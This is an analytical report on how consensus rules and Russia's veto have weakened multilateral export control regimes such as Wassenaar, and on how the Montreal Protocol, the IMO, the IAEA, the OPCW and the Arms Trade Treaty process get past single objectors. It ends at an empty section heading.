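Britain has kept its export controls close to the EU's since leaving the union. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes how the EU placed its extra entries in a separate "500 series" and Britain adopted similar ones a month later. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) attributes some of Britain's 2026 amendments to the regimes' 2025 reviews, and the controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and special materials to Britain's "wider international commitments". The government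 laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, to take effect on 1 December subject to parliamentary procedure, according to the updated text in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

Wassenaar's members planned to hold a Plenary in Vienna in December 2026. No outcome was public by 5 December, so it is not yet known whether Russia has stopped blocking any of the disputed items.

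### Speed, gaps and costs

Individual governments adopted controls outside Wassenaar faster than the EU as a whole did. France had its national controls in place less than two years after the invasion. The EU's common list came nearly 22 months after the Commission's policy paper, but less than six months after all the member states had declared their commitments. The shorter interval is a better guide to how fast the method can work now that the EU has settled on it.

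The EU is also slow to adopt controls that nobody blocks. The changes that Wassenaar's members had agreed by 4 December 2025 took effect in the EU only on 20 November 2026, almost a year later. GAO found that the EU needed only three months after the December 2000 plenary. The recent delay comes from the EU's own procedure, in which the Commission has to consult experts from the member states, draft the regulation and then wait two months for objections.

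National lists also still differ despite the common list. EU law partly remedies this. Once a government has notified the others of its national list, any of them may require a licence for exports of an item on it. The Commission published another compilation of these lists in July 2026 (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026), which shows that some governments still control more than the common list does. But governments need not use this power, so an item on one country's list can still be exported from another without a licence.

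Larger gaps remain outside Europe. CSIS counted eleven countries as eligible for the American exemption, and South Korea, a major chip producer and Wassenaar member, was not among them, nor were India and Türkiye. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not members of Wassenaar but adopt controls similar to its lists. They can copy the agreed text when an item enters the common list, but if 27 European governments and a few others adopt the item separately, each outside government has to decide whose version to follow, if any.

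Leaving Russia out mattered less. It is not an important supplier of chipmaking machines or quantum computers, so the countries that adopted controls without it lost few sales to Russian competitors. In the terms of Underdal's revised law, Russia had a formal veto but was not a pivotal party. Adopting controls without the objector would achieve much less if the objector were Japan or the Netherlands, whose companies make machines that few others can replace.

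Companies have had to do much of the work of dealing with several lists. Helder advises exporters to compare their products, software and technology with the new EU entries, retrain staff, and check for additional rules in each country where they operate. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU told the Commission that conflicting national rules were a particular problem for smaller companies. According to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026), the Commission opened a consultation in July 2026 on whether the regulation still served its purpose, and acknowledged that it might need to reduce the administrative burden.

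EU governments authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, or 3 percent of the EU's goods exports to the rest of the world (European Commission, *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports*, 2026). That figure covers everything on the control list, most of which was there before the dispute, so the new entries must affect much less trade.

Industry associations disagreed about what to do. VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering companies, wanted Wassenaar's members to implement the proposals under discussion whatever Russia did. Two Swedish associations wanted the EU to set up its own regime. Both positions called for a single set of rules, which a company that sells across Europe may value more than light rules.

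### Keeping Wassenaar or replacing it

SIPRI's researchers argue that Wassenaar has remained useful despite the veto. Its members used it to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing before adopting them outside the regime. To write a control, technical experts have to decide which measure of performance separates a militarily useful machine from a harmless one. Governments that had already done this together could adopt similar controls within months of each other.

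The European Commission could use Article 17(1) only because EU member states belonged to regimes through which they could accept commitments. If they had left Wassenaar in 2022, the Commission would have needed another legal basis or a new law.

This argument supports having a common forum, but it does not show that Russia must belong to it. The same experts could meet without Russia, and they might speak more freely, since a proposal to control a new machine can reveal to a rival what the proposers consider militarily important. A stronger reason to keep the present membership is that moving everyone else to a new body would be difficult.

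CSIS considered that difficulty serious. Many countries base their laws on Wassenaar's lists, so dissolving the arrangement could leave those laws without a foundation. Governments managed with CoCom's old lists after 1994, so the problem is solvable, but far more countries now depend on Wassenaar's. European governments also feared that a new regime would openly target China and endanger their trade with it. Wassenaar's controls name no country, so a wide range of governments can accept them more easily.

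Some experts cited by CSIS favour replacing Wassenaar with small groups modelled on the G7 that would include important technology producers such as South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. Casey noted in 2023 that several American policymakers and experts already wanted to coordinate with smaller groups of like-minded states. Casey also discussed the idea of a fifth regime alongside the existing four. Japan's trade ministry suggested in April 2024 that the government work more closely with non-members such as Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines. It also proposed stronger "catch-all" controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item if it may end up in a weapon. These controls need no international agreement on the item, but exporters and officials have to recognise the danger case by case.

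By June 2026 none of the proposals for a new regime had gained much support. SIPRI takes this as a sign that the existing regimes are hard to replace. The lack of support may also mean that the informal arrangements have worked well enough to make a new body seem unnecessary, or that nobody has been willing to lead one.

SIPRI instead suggests reviewing China's old applications to join Wassenaar and two of the other regimes. China has controlled exports of critical minerals and related technologies since 2023, partly in retaliation for American measures, and closer involvement might encourage it to follow common standards. SIPRI concedes that this would be very difficult at present. Full membership would also give China the same veto as Russia over additions to the control lists, and many recent proposals concern equipment that China wants to buy.

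A more immediate problem is the reduced role of the United States, which was until recently a leading member of all four regimes. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its officials' contact with foreign governments. SIPRI adds that the Trump administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China. An ally that gives up sales to maintain a shared security control risks seeing Washington drop its own matching control in a trade deal.

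The US administration's decision in 2025 to keep its experts at home weakens the alternatives to Wassenaar at least as much as Wassenaar itself. The 2024 exemption depends on American officials comparing their controls with those of other governments. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would have the United States work with partners to extend its restrictions on chipmaking equipment to their exports, but some American observers expect this to fail unless the administration resumes negotiating with those partners. In late 2024, CSIS concluded that a new regime might require the incoming administration to accept the limits of an "America First" policy on export controls.

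## How much of the weakening the decision rule explains

Throughout CoCom's existence, its members needed unanimity to change the control list. Under that rule they cut the list in the 1950s, kept the embargo fairly narrow in the 1960s, sought thousands of exceptions in the 1970s, tightened the controls in the 1980s and disbanded in the 1990s. The rule cannot explain these changes by itself, because it stayed the same. At most it affected how far and how fast each change went. The other possible causes are the members' fear of a common enemy, American pressure on allies, supply from countries outside the group, and the mix of governments inside it.

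Comparing periods and bodies that share a decision rule can show that these other causes matter, but it cannot measure the rule's effect. Measuring it would require a similar body with a different rule, and neither CoCom nor any of the four current regimes has added items by majority vote. Wassenaar dropped CoCom's veto over individual sales, but the enemy, the membership and American influence all changed within the same few years. The regimes also debate in secret, and they are not independent cases, because GAO counted 28 governments that belonged to all four in 2002.

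### The common threat

CoCom's revival in the 1980s shows that a body can strengthen its controls under unanimity, even though any member can block an addition. At a summit in Ottawa in July 1981, Ronald Reagan persuaded the allies to hold CoCom's first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years. They met the following January, ordered a full review of the list and called for national controls of "equal effectiveness". By 1985 they had added items including certain machine tools and telephone switching equipment, and had set up a group of military advisers.

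The 1987 National Academies panel attributed this success to a belief, which no ally seriously disputed, that Soviet purchases of advanced Western technology were a military threat. The members tightened their controls during a deep recession, when they had more reason than usual to want the sales. But Washington was also pressing them hard in those years, so the shared belief cannot explain all of the success.

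Fear had a similar effect on the Nuclear Suppliers Group after the 1991 Gulf War led to the exposure of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. In 1992 the members agreed to require "full-scope safeguards", meaning that a buyer must accept international inspection of all its nuclear facilities, not only those that use the imported item. They also created controls on dual-use items. The group worked by consensus, and Russia was a member.

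By then, the fear was fading in CoCom. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) found that support for controls on dual-use items was eroding, especially for the less sophisticated ones. According to the political scientist Michael Mastanduno's essay *The United States Defiant* (1991), the Bush administration agreed to drastic cuts in June 1990 mainly because it worried that CoCom would otherwise collapse. The United States could still veto every removal, but the veto was of little use if the other members were ready to leave. When Soviet forces cracked down in Lithuania early in 1991, the administration delayed talks on a new, much shorter list, but it accepted the list that May.

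The loss of an enemy better explains why members wanted fewer controls than why they abolished the committee. NATO also decides by consensus and lost the same enemy, yet it survived and took in new members.

### American aid and American leadership

The United States usually wanted stricter controls than its allies did, so a loss of American power over them should have weakened CoCom. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, American economic leverage created CoCom and held it together in its early years. The fall in American aid between 1949 and 1955 seems to match the shortening of the control list, but the match is weaker for the years in between.

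| Year | US aid to Western Europe | Military share of the aid | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe | Entries on the embargo list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | $6.3 billion | 0% | $1.8 billion | 86 (November) |
| 1950 | $3.9 billion | 1% | $1.5 billion | no count |
| 1951 | $2.9 billion | 21% | $1.8 billion | 270 (November) |
| 1952 | $2.4 billion | 43% | $1.7 billion | 285 (January) |
| 1953 | $4.1 billion | 69% | $1.7 billion | no count |
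| 1954 | $2.9 billion | 78% | $2.0 billion | 265 (March), 170 (August) |
| 1955 | $2.0 billion | 77% | $2.5 billion | no count |

Aid fell by more than half between 1949 and 1951, while the list tripled in length. Some of that growth came from CoCom starting work. But the list was longest in 1952, and the members cut it by a third in 1954, when aid was higher. The Korean War, which lasted from June 1950 to July 1953, fits the dates better than aid does.

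American aid had also become mostly military, with nearly four fifths of it in that form by 1954. Stopping it would have meant disarming the countries that the United States was arming against the Soviet Union, so allies had good reason to doubt that a president would carry out a threat to do so.

No president ever carried out the Battle Act's threat to end aid. The threat may have deterred the allies so well that no president had to, or presidents may have preferred to avoid the quarrel. The Office of Technology Assessment left the question open, but Mastanduno's earlier study, *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988), supports the second explanation. In early 1950, officials in the Commerce and Defense departments suggested coercing the allies if top-level talks failed, but the State Department opposed this and prevailed. The following year, some senators wanted a harsher law that left the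 president no discretion, but the Senate chose the Battle Act, which had an escape clause. The study attributes the allies' greater willingness to restrict trade to the Korean War, which made a Soviet attack on Europe seem more likely.

The veto gave Washington something to trade. When CoCom's members cut its three industrial lists from 474 items to 252 in August 1954, American officials obtained better enforcement from the allies in a tacit exchange. Under majority voting, the allies could have shortened the lists without improving enforcement.

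#### The Siberian pipeline

In 1982, after Poland imposed martial law, the Reagan administration used open coercion to try to stop West European companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. It claimed authority over American-owned subsidiaries in Europe and over European companies that worked under American licences, and it applied the ban even to deals already concluded. European governments protested that this was "contrary to international law", and the United States imposed sanctions on companies that defied the ban. American companies lobbied against the sanctions, Reagan lifted them that November, and the pipeline went ahead.

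The possible causes are easier to separate in this dispute than in most. In the same year and under the same rule, the allies refused to give up the pipeline but agreed to strengthen CoCom. They accepted that advanced machine tools were a military matter but regarded the gas deal as ordinary trade. The unanimity rule had helped them resist American proposals to control oil and gas equipment, but the United States did no better when it acted without their consent.

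#### Mastanduno's account and a different one

Mastanduno explains CoCom's periods of strength and weakness largely by how well the United States led it. His history of the committee, *Economic Containment*, treats the 1980s as a struggle by American leaders to strengthen it. As CoCom's main guardian, the United States had to bring in outside suppliers and press members whose enforcement was weak. When West Germany and Japan seemed slow to cooperate in the 1980s, American officials used controls on exports to those two countries as leverage.

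A regime's leading member can also weaken it. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, argue that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s because its members had agreed on a narrow embargo of militarily important goods. In the 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions, and other members did the same. The Nixon administration, for example, let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. The US government also tightened and loosened controls to punish or reward Soviet behaviour, which annoyed allies that had agreed only to limit Soviet military power.

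The account fits the record, but leadership is hard to measure apart from its results, since how well the United States led seems to depend on whether controls tightened. The claim about exceptions is easier to check. American exporters did receive about half of the exceptions CoCom approved in the 1970s, though this doesn't show that other members were following the American example.

Cupitt and Grillot (1997), in *COCOM Is Dead, Long Live COCOM*, emphasize that the members' export controls outlived the committee. Explanations that rely only on a common enemy or on American pressure have trouble accounting for this. Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of COCOM*, tests three theories on the same events: realism, which stresses power and threats; neoliberalism, which stresses the practical benefits of institutions; and constructivism, which stresses shared ideas and identities. National laws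 and habits of cooperation evidently can outlast the conditions that produced them. However, the members kept the lists, which were the less demanding part of the system, and dropped the veto over sales.

### Suppliers outside the group

A regime's voting rule cannot control what countries outside the regime sell. In the 1950s the United States could deal with such sales through confidential arrangements with Sweden and Switzerland, backed by the threat of sanctions. By 1989 American negotiators were talking to Indonesia, Malaysia, Taiwan, Pakistan and Brazil, among others. They could offer or withhold American technology, an approach that had some success earlier in the decade, when South Korea, Sweden and Austria tightened their controls and Spain joined CoCom.

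*Finding Common Ground* nevertheless called the threat to withhold technology "hollow", because uncooperative countries got their licences almost as easily as cooperative ones. In 1989 the United States approved 4,960 export licences for Taiwan and rejected 12, and approved 1,637 for Switzerland and rejected one. Switzerland cooperated, while Taiwan had no formal export control system and no agreement with CoCom or Washington. Applications took an average of 17 working days for Taiwan and 9 for Switzerland, so the main penalty for not cooperating was waiting eight more working days.

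The National Academies panel wanted CoCom to control only items produced solely in member states and fully cooperating countries. By that standard, removing many items from the list did not weaken the embargo, because the Soviet Union could already buy them elsewhere.

Supply from countries outside a regime matters less for equipment that few companies can make. The Soviet Union bought its propeller-milling machines from companies in Japan and Norway, both CoCom members. Outside supply matters a great deal for missiles. GAO reported that North Korea, which belongs to none of the regimes, had sold missile equipment and expertise to Iran.

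### The same rule with and without Russia

Wassenaar began with 16 more members than CoCom had when it ended. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's history, six of them were countries that had cooperated with CoCom without being members, such as Austria and Sweden. The others were Russia, seven other formerly communist states, Argentina and South Korea.

*Finding Common Ground* predicted that as a regime took in more countries and widened its aims, its members would find it harder to specify whom and what they were controlling, although any sanctions they did agree on would have more force. Wassenaar's members later failed repeatedly to name countries of concern, whereas CoCom's members had known whom they were embargoing.

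The Australia Group is a useful comparison because in 2002 it also had 33 members and worked by consensus. One government, which GAO did not name, said agreement was easier there because Russia was not a member. This is only one opinion, but the regimes' responses to the September 2001 terrorist attacks provide a rough check on it.

| Regime | Members in 2002 | Russia a member? | Response to the attacks by October 2002 |
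|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | 33 | No | Made counterterrorism an official purpose; added controls on toxins, biological equipment and the transfer of knowledge |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 33 | Yes | Added wording that urged members to keep arms from terrorists |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 40 | Yes | Was considering new guidance for licensing officers |
| MTCR | 33 | Yes | Announced further study |

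The Australia Group, which does not include Russia, went furthest. But terrorists are more likely to seek a toxin than a ballistic missile, so the group had more reason to act regardless of its membership. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 reforms also show that Russia's membership does not always prevent stricter controls.

What a regime controls probably also affects how much it weakens. In *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*, Ford (2022) judges the effort against weapons of mass destruction "still viable" but the structures for controlling advanced conventional weapons unfit for their purpose. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar both work by consensus and include Russia, so neither the rule nor Russian membership can explain a difference between them. Wassenaar's lists affect far more ordinary trade, and its members agree less about which buyers are dangerous.

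### Two decisions about India

Even near-unanimous disapproval may not stop a member. India had nuclear weapons and allowed inspections at only some of its nuclear facilities, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group's members had committed not to supply it. Russia nonetheless planned to sell India fuel for the Tarapur power reactors, which were under international inspection, and relied on an exemption for safety. At a special meeting in December 2000, 32 of 34 members declared that the sale would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments, but Russia shipped the fuel the next month.

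Several governments and the European Union protested, and the US State Department publicly condemned the sale. The consensus rule had not prevented the 32 from stating their view, and a formal vote against the sale would have passed even if it had required a nine-tenths majority. But the group had no power over individual exports and no penalty for breaking a commitment, and it would have needed at least one of these to stop the shipment.

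In 2008 the consensus rule favoured members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group that wanted to restrict nuclear trade with India. The United States had negotiated a civil nuclear agreement with India and needed the group to waive its requirement for full-scope safeguards. The requirement would stay in place unless every member agreed to waive it. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the governments that resisted, and a first meeting in August ended without a decision. The United States lobbied the holdouts intensively, and India publicly repeated its pledge not to test nuclear weapons. On 6 September the last objectors gave way and the group granted the waiver.

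Each holdout had the formal power to stop the waiver, and together they won time and some changes to the text. But a small country that depends on American goodwill has a lot to lose by standing alone against the United States. Russia faces no comparable pressure in Wassenaar, since its relations with most of the other members have already broken down. It can therefore use the same veto much more freely today than Ireland could in 2008.

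### What consensus protects

The regimes' members have their own reasons to keep the consensus rule. State and Commerce Department officials told GAO that it can help the United States by blocking proposals the country might oppose. The dispute over fast computers was an example at the time.

GAO still recommended that the State Department look for ways to improve the regimes, possibly including different decision-making procedures. The department replied that it would consider this in a review the president had ordered. *GAO Says Multilateral Export Control Regimes Too Weak* reports that when Boese asked about the review, several State Department and White House officials had never heard of it.

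*Finding Common Ground* defends consensus on grounds that do not depend on American interests. Governments cooperated in CoCom without a treaty because its purpose was narrow and consensus gave every member influence over what the group did. For more than forty years, they let foreign officials block sales by domestic companies, although no law required them to. They would probably not have given that power to a majority that could overrule them.

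Majority voting would also have weakened CoCom's controls because, according to Mastanduno, most members wanted them to cover only items of direct military use and to interfere with trade as little as possible. The American veto could not stop that majority indefinitely, as the cuts of 1954 and 1990 show, but it slowed the decline and sometimes won concessions.

Since 2022, Russia's objections have evidently kept new controls off Wassenaar's common list. This is the clearest case in which the consensus rule itself weakened a control. But the main suppliers adopted many of the blocked controls anyway, so the damage was mostly delay and gaps where other members did not adopt them.

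## How other treaties overcome a single objector

Unlike the export control regimes, many international bodies can adopt a measure even if a member objects. Some vote when consensus fails, usually requiring a supermajority such as two thirds. In shipping, a rule change takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object. In 2013, after three states blocked the text of an arms treaty, its supporters put the text to a vote in another forum.

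| Treaty or body | Decision | What it takes | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Tighten the limits on a listed chemical | Two thirds of the votes, with a majority in each of two groups of countries | Every party |
| International Maritime Organization | Change a technical rule | A two-thirds vote, then too few objections by a set date | Every party that has not objected |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Find that a state has broken its inspection agreement | More than half the votes on a 35-member board | Nobody is newly bound |
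| Chemical Weapons Convention | Settle a matter of substance | Two thirds of the votes, after a day's delay | The organisation and its members |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Adopt the text of the treaty | A vote in the UN General Assembly | Only states that join |

### Stricter limits on chemicals already listed

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Like a control list, it has to keep up with new science and new products. Its parties can change it in two ways. An adjustment changes the size or timing of the cuts for a chemical the protocol already covers. An amendment changes the treaty itself, for example by adding a chemical.

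Under the Montreal Protocol, the secretariat must send a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before they meet. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the proposal "as a last resort", according to the text published by Japan's trade ministry, METI. The two thirds must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The result binds every party and normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary sends it out, according to the clause quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

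The London Amendment of 1990 (text reproduced by UNEP, the UN's environment programme) introduced the requirement for two majorities. Under the original rule, the two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, so a few large consumers could together stop an adjustment. Under the new rule, if 80 developing countries and 40 others vote, a proposal backed by all 80 of the first group and 10 of the second wins three quarters of the votes but fails, because it needs at least 21 of the 40. Either group can block an adjustment, but no single country can.

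The London meeting shows how much faster an adjustment is than an amendment. On 29 June 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by 2000. The 1987 text had required only halving them. This adjustment took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), and bound every party. The same meeting adopted an amendment that added further chemicals, including the solvent carbon tetrachloride. The amendment needed ratification by 20 parties, came into force only in August 1992, and applied only to states that had ratified it.

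In practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, including those made in Copenhagen in 1992. The possibility of a vote may still have mattered, because a government cannot count on keeping the existing limits by holding out.

States made a limited concession when they accepted this rule, because they could be outvoted only on chemicals they had already agreed to control. Developing countries had ten extra years to make the cuts and, from 1990, a fund that paid their additional costs. The protocol also discourages countries from staying out by restricting trade in the chemicals with those that have not joined. An objector can decline to ratify an amendment, but it cannot opt out of an adjustment. It can ask the other parties for an exemption for essential uses, or leave the protocol with a year's notice.

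### Silence as acceptance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, once required two thirds of a convention's parties to formally accept an amendment before it took effect. Governments could therefore block an amendment by doing nothing. IMO's *Conventions* notes that none of the repeated amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances to come into force.

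The IMO's solution was tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect on a set date unless enough members object. Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, the parties adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority of those voting, then have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if objections come from a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets make up half the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends.

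Suppose a treaty has 108 parties, of which 60 support an amendment, 10 oppose it and 38 never respond. Under tacit acceptance the amendment takes effect, because blocking it would take 36 objections. Under the older rule it fails, because it needs 72 acceptances.

In July 2011 the parties used this procedure to adopt the first energy efficiency standards for new ships. According to the IMO's record, supporters spent a long time seeking consensus and accepted a clause that let governments postpone the standards for their own ships. Several developing countries still wanted to wait for a companion resolution on technical help, which the meeting had failed to finish. Saudi Arabia forced a vote, and the standards passed by 49 to 5 with 2 abstentions, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment (2011). China, Brazil, Chile and Kuwait also voted against. India and South Africa had objections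 too, but could not vote because they had not joined the relevant part of the treaty. The standards took effect in January 2013.

A government that objects in time is not bound by the amendment, which helps explain why states accepted the procedure. But the exemption does little for its shipowners, because MARPOL bars its parties from treating ships from outside more favourably than their own. A ship flying the objector's flag can therefore face the standard whenever it calls at another party's port. Shipowners also benefit from knowing in advance when a rule will take effect. BIMCO, a large association of shipowners, calls this certainty crucial to the industry in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025).

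#### A charge on emissions

Tacit acceptance has worked much less well for a more ambitious measure. In April 2025 the IMO approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would limit the greenhouse gas emissions of ships' fuel and make ships that exceeded the limits pay into a fund. The parties met in October to adopt it. The United States, which had threatened supporters with port levies, visa restrictions and tariffs, proposed requiring governments to opt in after the vote, according to gCaptain (2025). Many members backed the idea. The draft's fixed dates assumed tacit acceptance, so an opt-in rule could have delayed the framework for years or stopped it.

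BIMCO reports that some governments also objected on legal grounds that a fund collecting vast sums went beyond MARPOL's purpose, although the IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could decide to include it. Before the members could vote on which procedure to use, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. That was well short of two thirds, but an adjournment needed only a majority.

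The parties met again in the week ending 4 December 2026 and still did not vote on the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most parties, including the EU, China and Brazil, supported it, but the parties approved the outline of a weaker text, with rules that would start in 2029 instead of 2027. According to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026), the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the later work on guidelines and verification harder.

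"Most parties" may have meant fewer than two thirds, so the supporters might have lost a vote. But Dominguez's argument would apply even if they had won, because governments have to inspect the ships and certify the fuels themselves, and a large minority that rejected the framework could have done this badly or not at all. The IMO's procedure can overcome five objectors but is of little use against a coalition of dozens led by the United States.

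### Findings against Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for the purposes they have declared. If its inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who passes it to the agency's board of 35 states. The board decides by a simple majority of those voting whether the state has failed to comply. It can call on the state to correct the breach, and it can report the state to the UN Security Council.

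The board has treated the finding and the report to the Security Council as separate decisions, which leaves time for negotiation between them. In Iran's case, the report came over four months after the finding the first time and fifteen months after it the second.

| Date | Decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
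| February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025 | Second finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Demand for full compliance | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Demand to declare uranium stocks and admit inspectors | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Second report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Abstentions do not count. If the board had needed two thirds of all its members, or 24 votes, every resolution of 2025 and 2026 would have failed, although none of them drew more than three votes against. Under consensus, the decisions of 2005 and 2006 would have failed too.

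The board's vote has no direct effect on what the Security Council does next. In February 2006 Russia and China voted to report Iran to the Council, which imposed sanctions that December. In September 2026 Russia, China and Niger voted against a referral. A report in Gulf News called the referral symbolic because Russia and China could block new sanctions. States tolerate majority votes on the board because it judges only whether a state has kept an agreement it signed, and any serious penalty depends on the Security Council, where the great powers can veto sanctions.

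A state that loses such a vote can retaliate against the inspectors. Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reports that Iran announced a new enrichment site on the day of the June 2025 finding. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. After the November resolution, Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspections would resume, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), an account from the Iranian side, reports that lawmakers submitted a bill in September 2026 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges Iran to accept inspections.

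It is hard to know how much of this the votes caused. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's government blamed the Israeli and American attacks for its refusal to admit inspectors. Iran would probably have restricted access to bombed sites even without the votes. The November cancellation is the clearest direct response to a vote.

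### Who used chemical weapons in Syria

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention meet in a conference to decide matters of substance, and they first try for consensus. If they can't reach it, the chair must delay the vote for 24 hours and keep looking for agreement. If there is still no consensus, two thirds of those present and voting can decide.

The members used this rule to get around a Russian veto in the UN Security Council. Until 2017 a panel set up by the Council identified who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. According to The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological weapons, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate after the panel blamed Syrian forces for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Britain and several allies then asked for a special session of the conference, where Russia had one vote like every other member. A session needed the support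 of a third of the members, and *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that more than 64 agreed.

On 27 June 2018 the conference rejected five amendments and passed the British-led proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. McLeish's chapter *Chemical weapons* in SIPRI's yearbook lists China, India, Iran and South Africa among those that voted with Russia against it. The proposal received 77 percent of the votes cast. If abstentions had counted, it would have received 62 percent and failed.

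The decision tasked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, with naming those responsible for attacks in Syria. Russia argued that only the Security Council could do this, and Iran argued that the convention gave the OPCW no such right. These objections mattered because an amendment to the convention fails if even one party votes against it. If the new task had required an amendment, as the opponents maintained, Russia could have blocked it alone. The majority instead treated it as an ordinary decision under the existing text, which a two-thirds vote could pass. States had accepted two-thirds voting in a treaty that let any one of them block an amendment, and in 2018 the majority also decided what counted as an amendment.

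The losing side then opposed funding for the new work. In October the OPCW's 41-member executive council voted 27 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a budget that included the funds. The budget failed because the council needs the votes of two thirds of all its members, which is 28. The full conference needs only two thirds of those voting, and it passed the budget by 99 to 27 in November, after a delay of about a month. It also rejected a proposal by Russia and China to send the plans to a working group for review.

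The new investigators began work, although Syria refused to cooperate. In reports in 2020 and 2021, they held the Syrian air force responsible for several attacks. After talks on a consensus text failed, the conference suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*.

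Members still reached consensus on other matters. In October 2018, during the budget dispute, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding to the convention's lists the type of nerve agent used that year in an attack in Salisbury, England, that Britain blamed on Russia. Members adopted the addition by consensus in November 2019, along with one that Russia had proposed.

### A blocked treaty moves to the General Assembly

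The Arms Trade Treaty sets common standards for exports of conventional arms. For example, it forbids a government to approve an export if it knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide. The UN General Assembly called a conference to negotiate the treaty under a consensus rule, which the United States had made a condition of its support. The first attempt ended in July 2012, when the United States, Russia and others asked for more time.

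On 28 March 2013, at the end of a second conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the final text. But the General Assembly had asked the conference's president to report back as soon as it ended, so supporters could take the text there. On 2 April, the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The same three states voted against it, and Russia, China and India abstained. The treaty came into force on 24 December 2014, after 50 states had ratified it.

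States could accept this procedure because it imposed no obligations on states that did not want them. Iran lost only the power to stop other countries from having a treaty. The EU later did something similar when it adopted controls that Russia had blocked in Wassenaar.

However, the treaty does not bind the countries that stayed out. The United States signed it but has never ratified it, and Russia has not signed, so two of the world's largest arms exporters are not parties. China joined in 2020. The years of consensus talks also left ammunition under weaker rules than weapons, partly because the United States opposed covering it fully. The treaty's supporters had accepted the weaker rules to win unanimous agreement and kept them when they moved to a vote.

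### Reservations, defiance and exit

A state that loses a vote can sometimes enter a reservation or an objection, a formal statement that the decision does not apply to it. It can also stay a member and ignore the decision, as Iran has done with the IAEA's demands, or it can leave.

Members of the International Whaling Commission have both objected to its decisions and left it. The commission can change catch limits with three quarters of the votes cast, but a member that objects within 90 days is not bound by the change. In 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7 to end commercial whaling from the middle of the decade. Norway objected, remained a member, and still hunts whales commercially without breaking the rules. Japan also objected but withdrew its objection under American pressure, which included a threat to its fishing rights in American waters. It then kept hunting under an exception for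 scientific research.

In September 2018 the International Whaling Commission rejected Japan's proposal to allow commercial whaling again, by 41 votes to 27. Japan announced its withdrawal that December, left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. It now hunts only in its own waters and has given up its Antarctic hunt, so leaving did not simply free it to catch more whales.

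Norway's right to object weakened the ban but also removed Norway's main reason to leave. Once Japan had given up the same right, it could resume commercial whaling only by persuading the majority or leaving. How much an objection harms the other members depends on whether they can enforce the rule themselves. Countries can refuse port entry to a ship that falls below the common standard, whatever flag it flies, but they cannot control what a Norwegian whaler does in Norwegian waters.

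### When an outvoted state will comply

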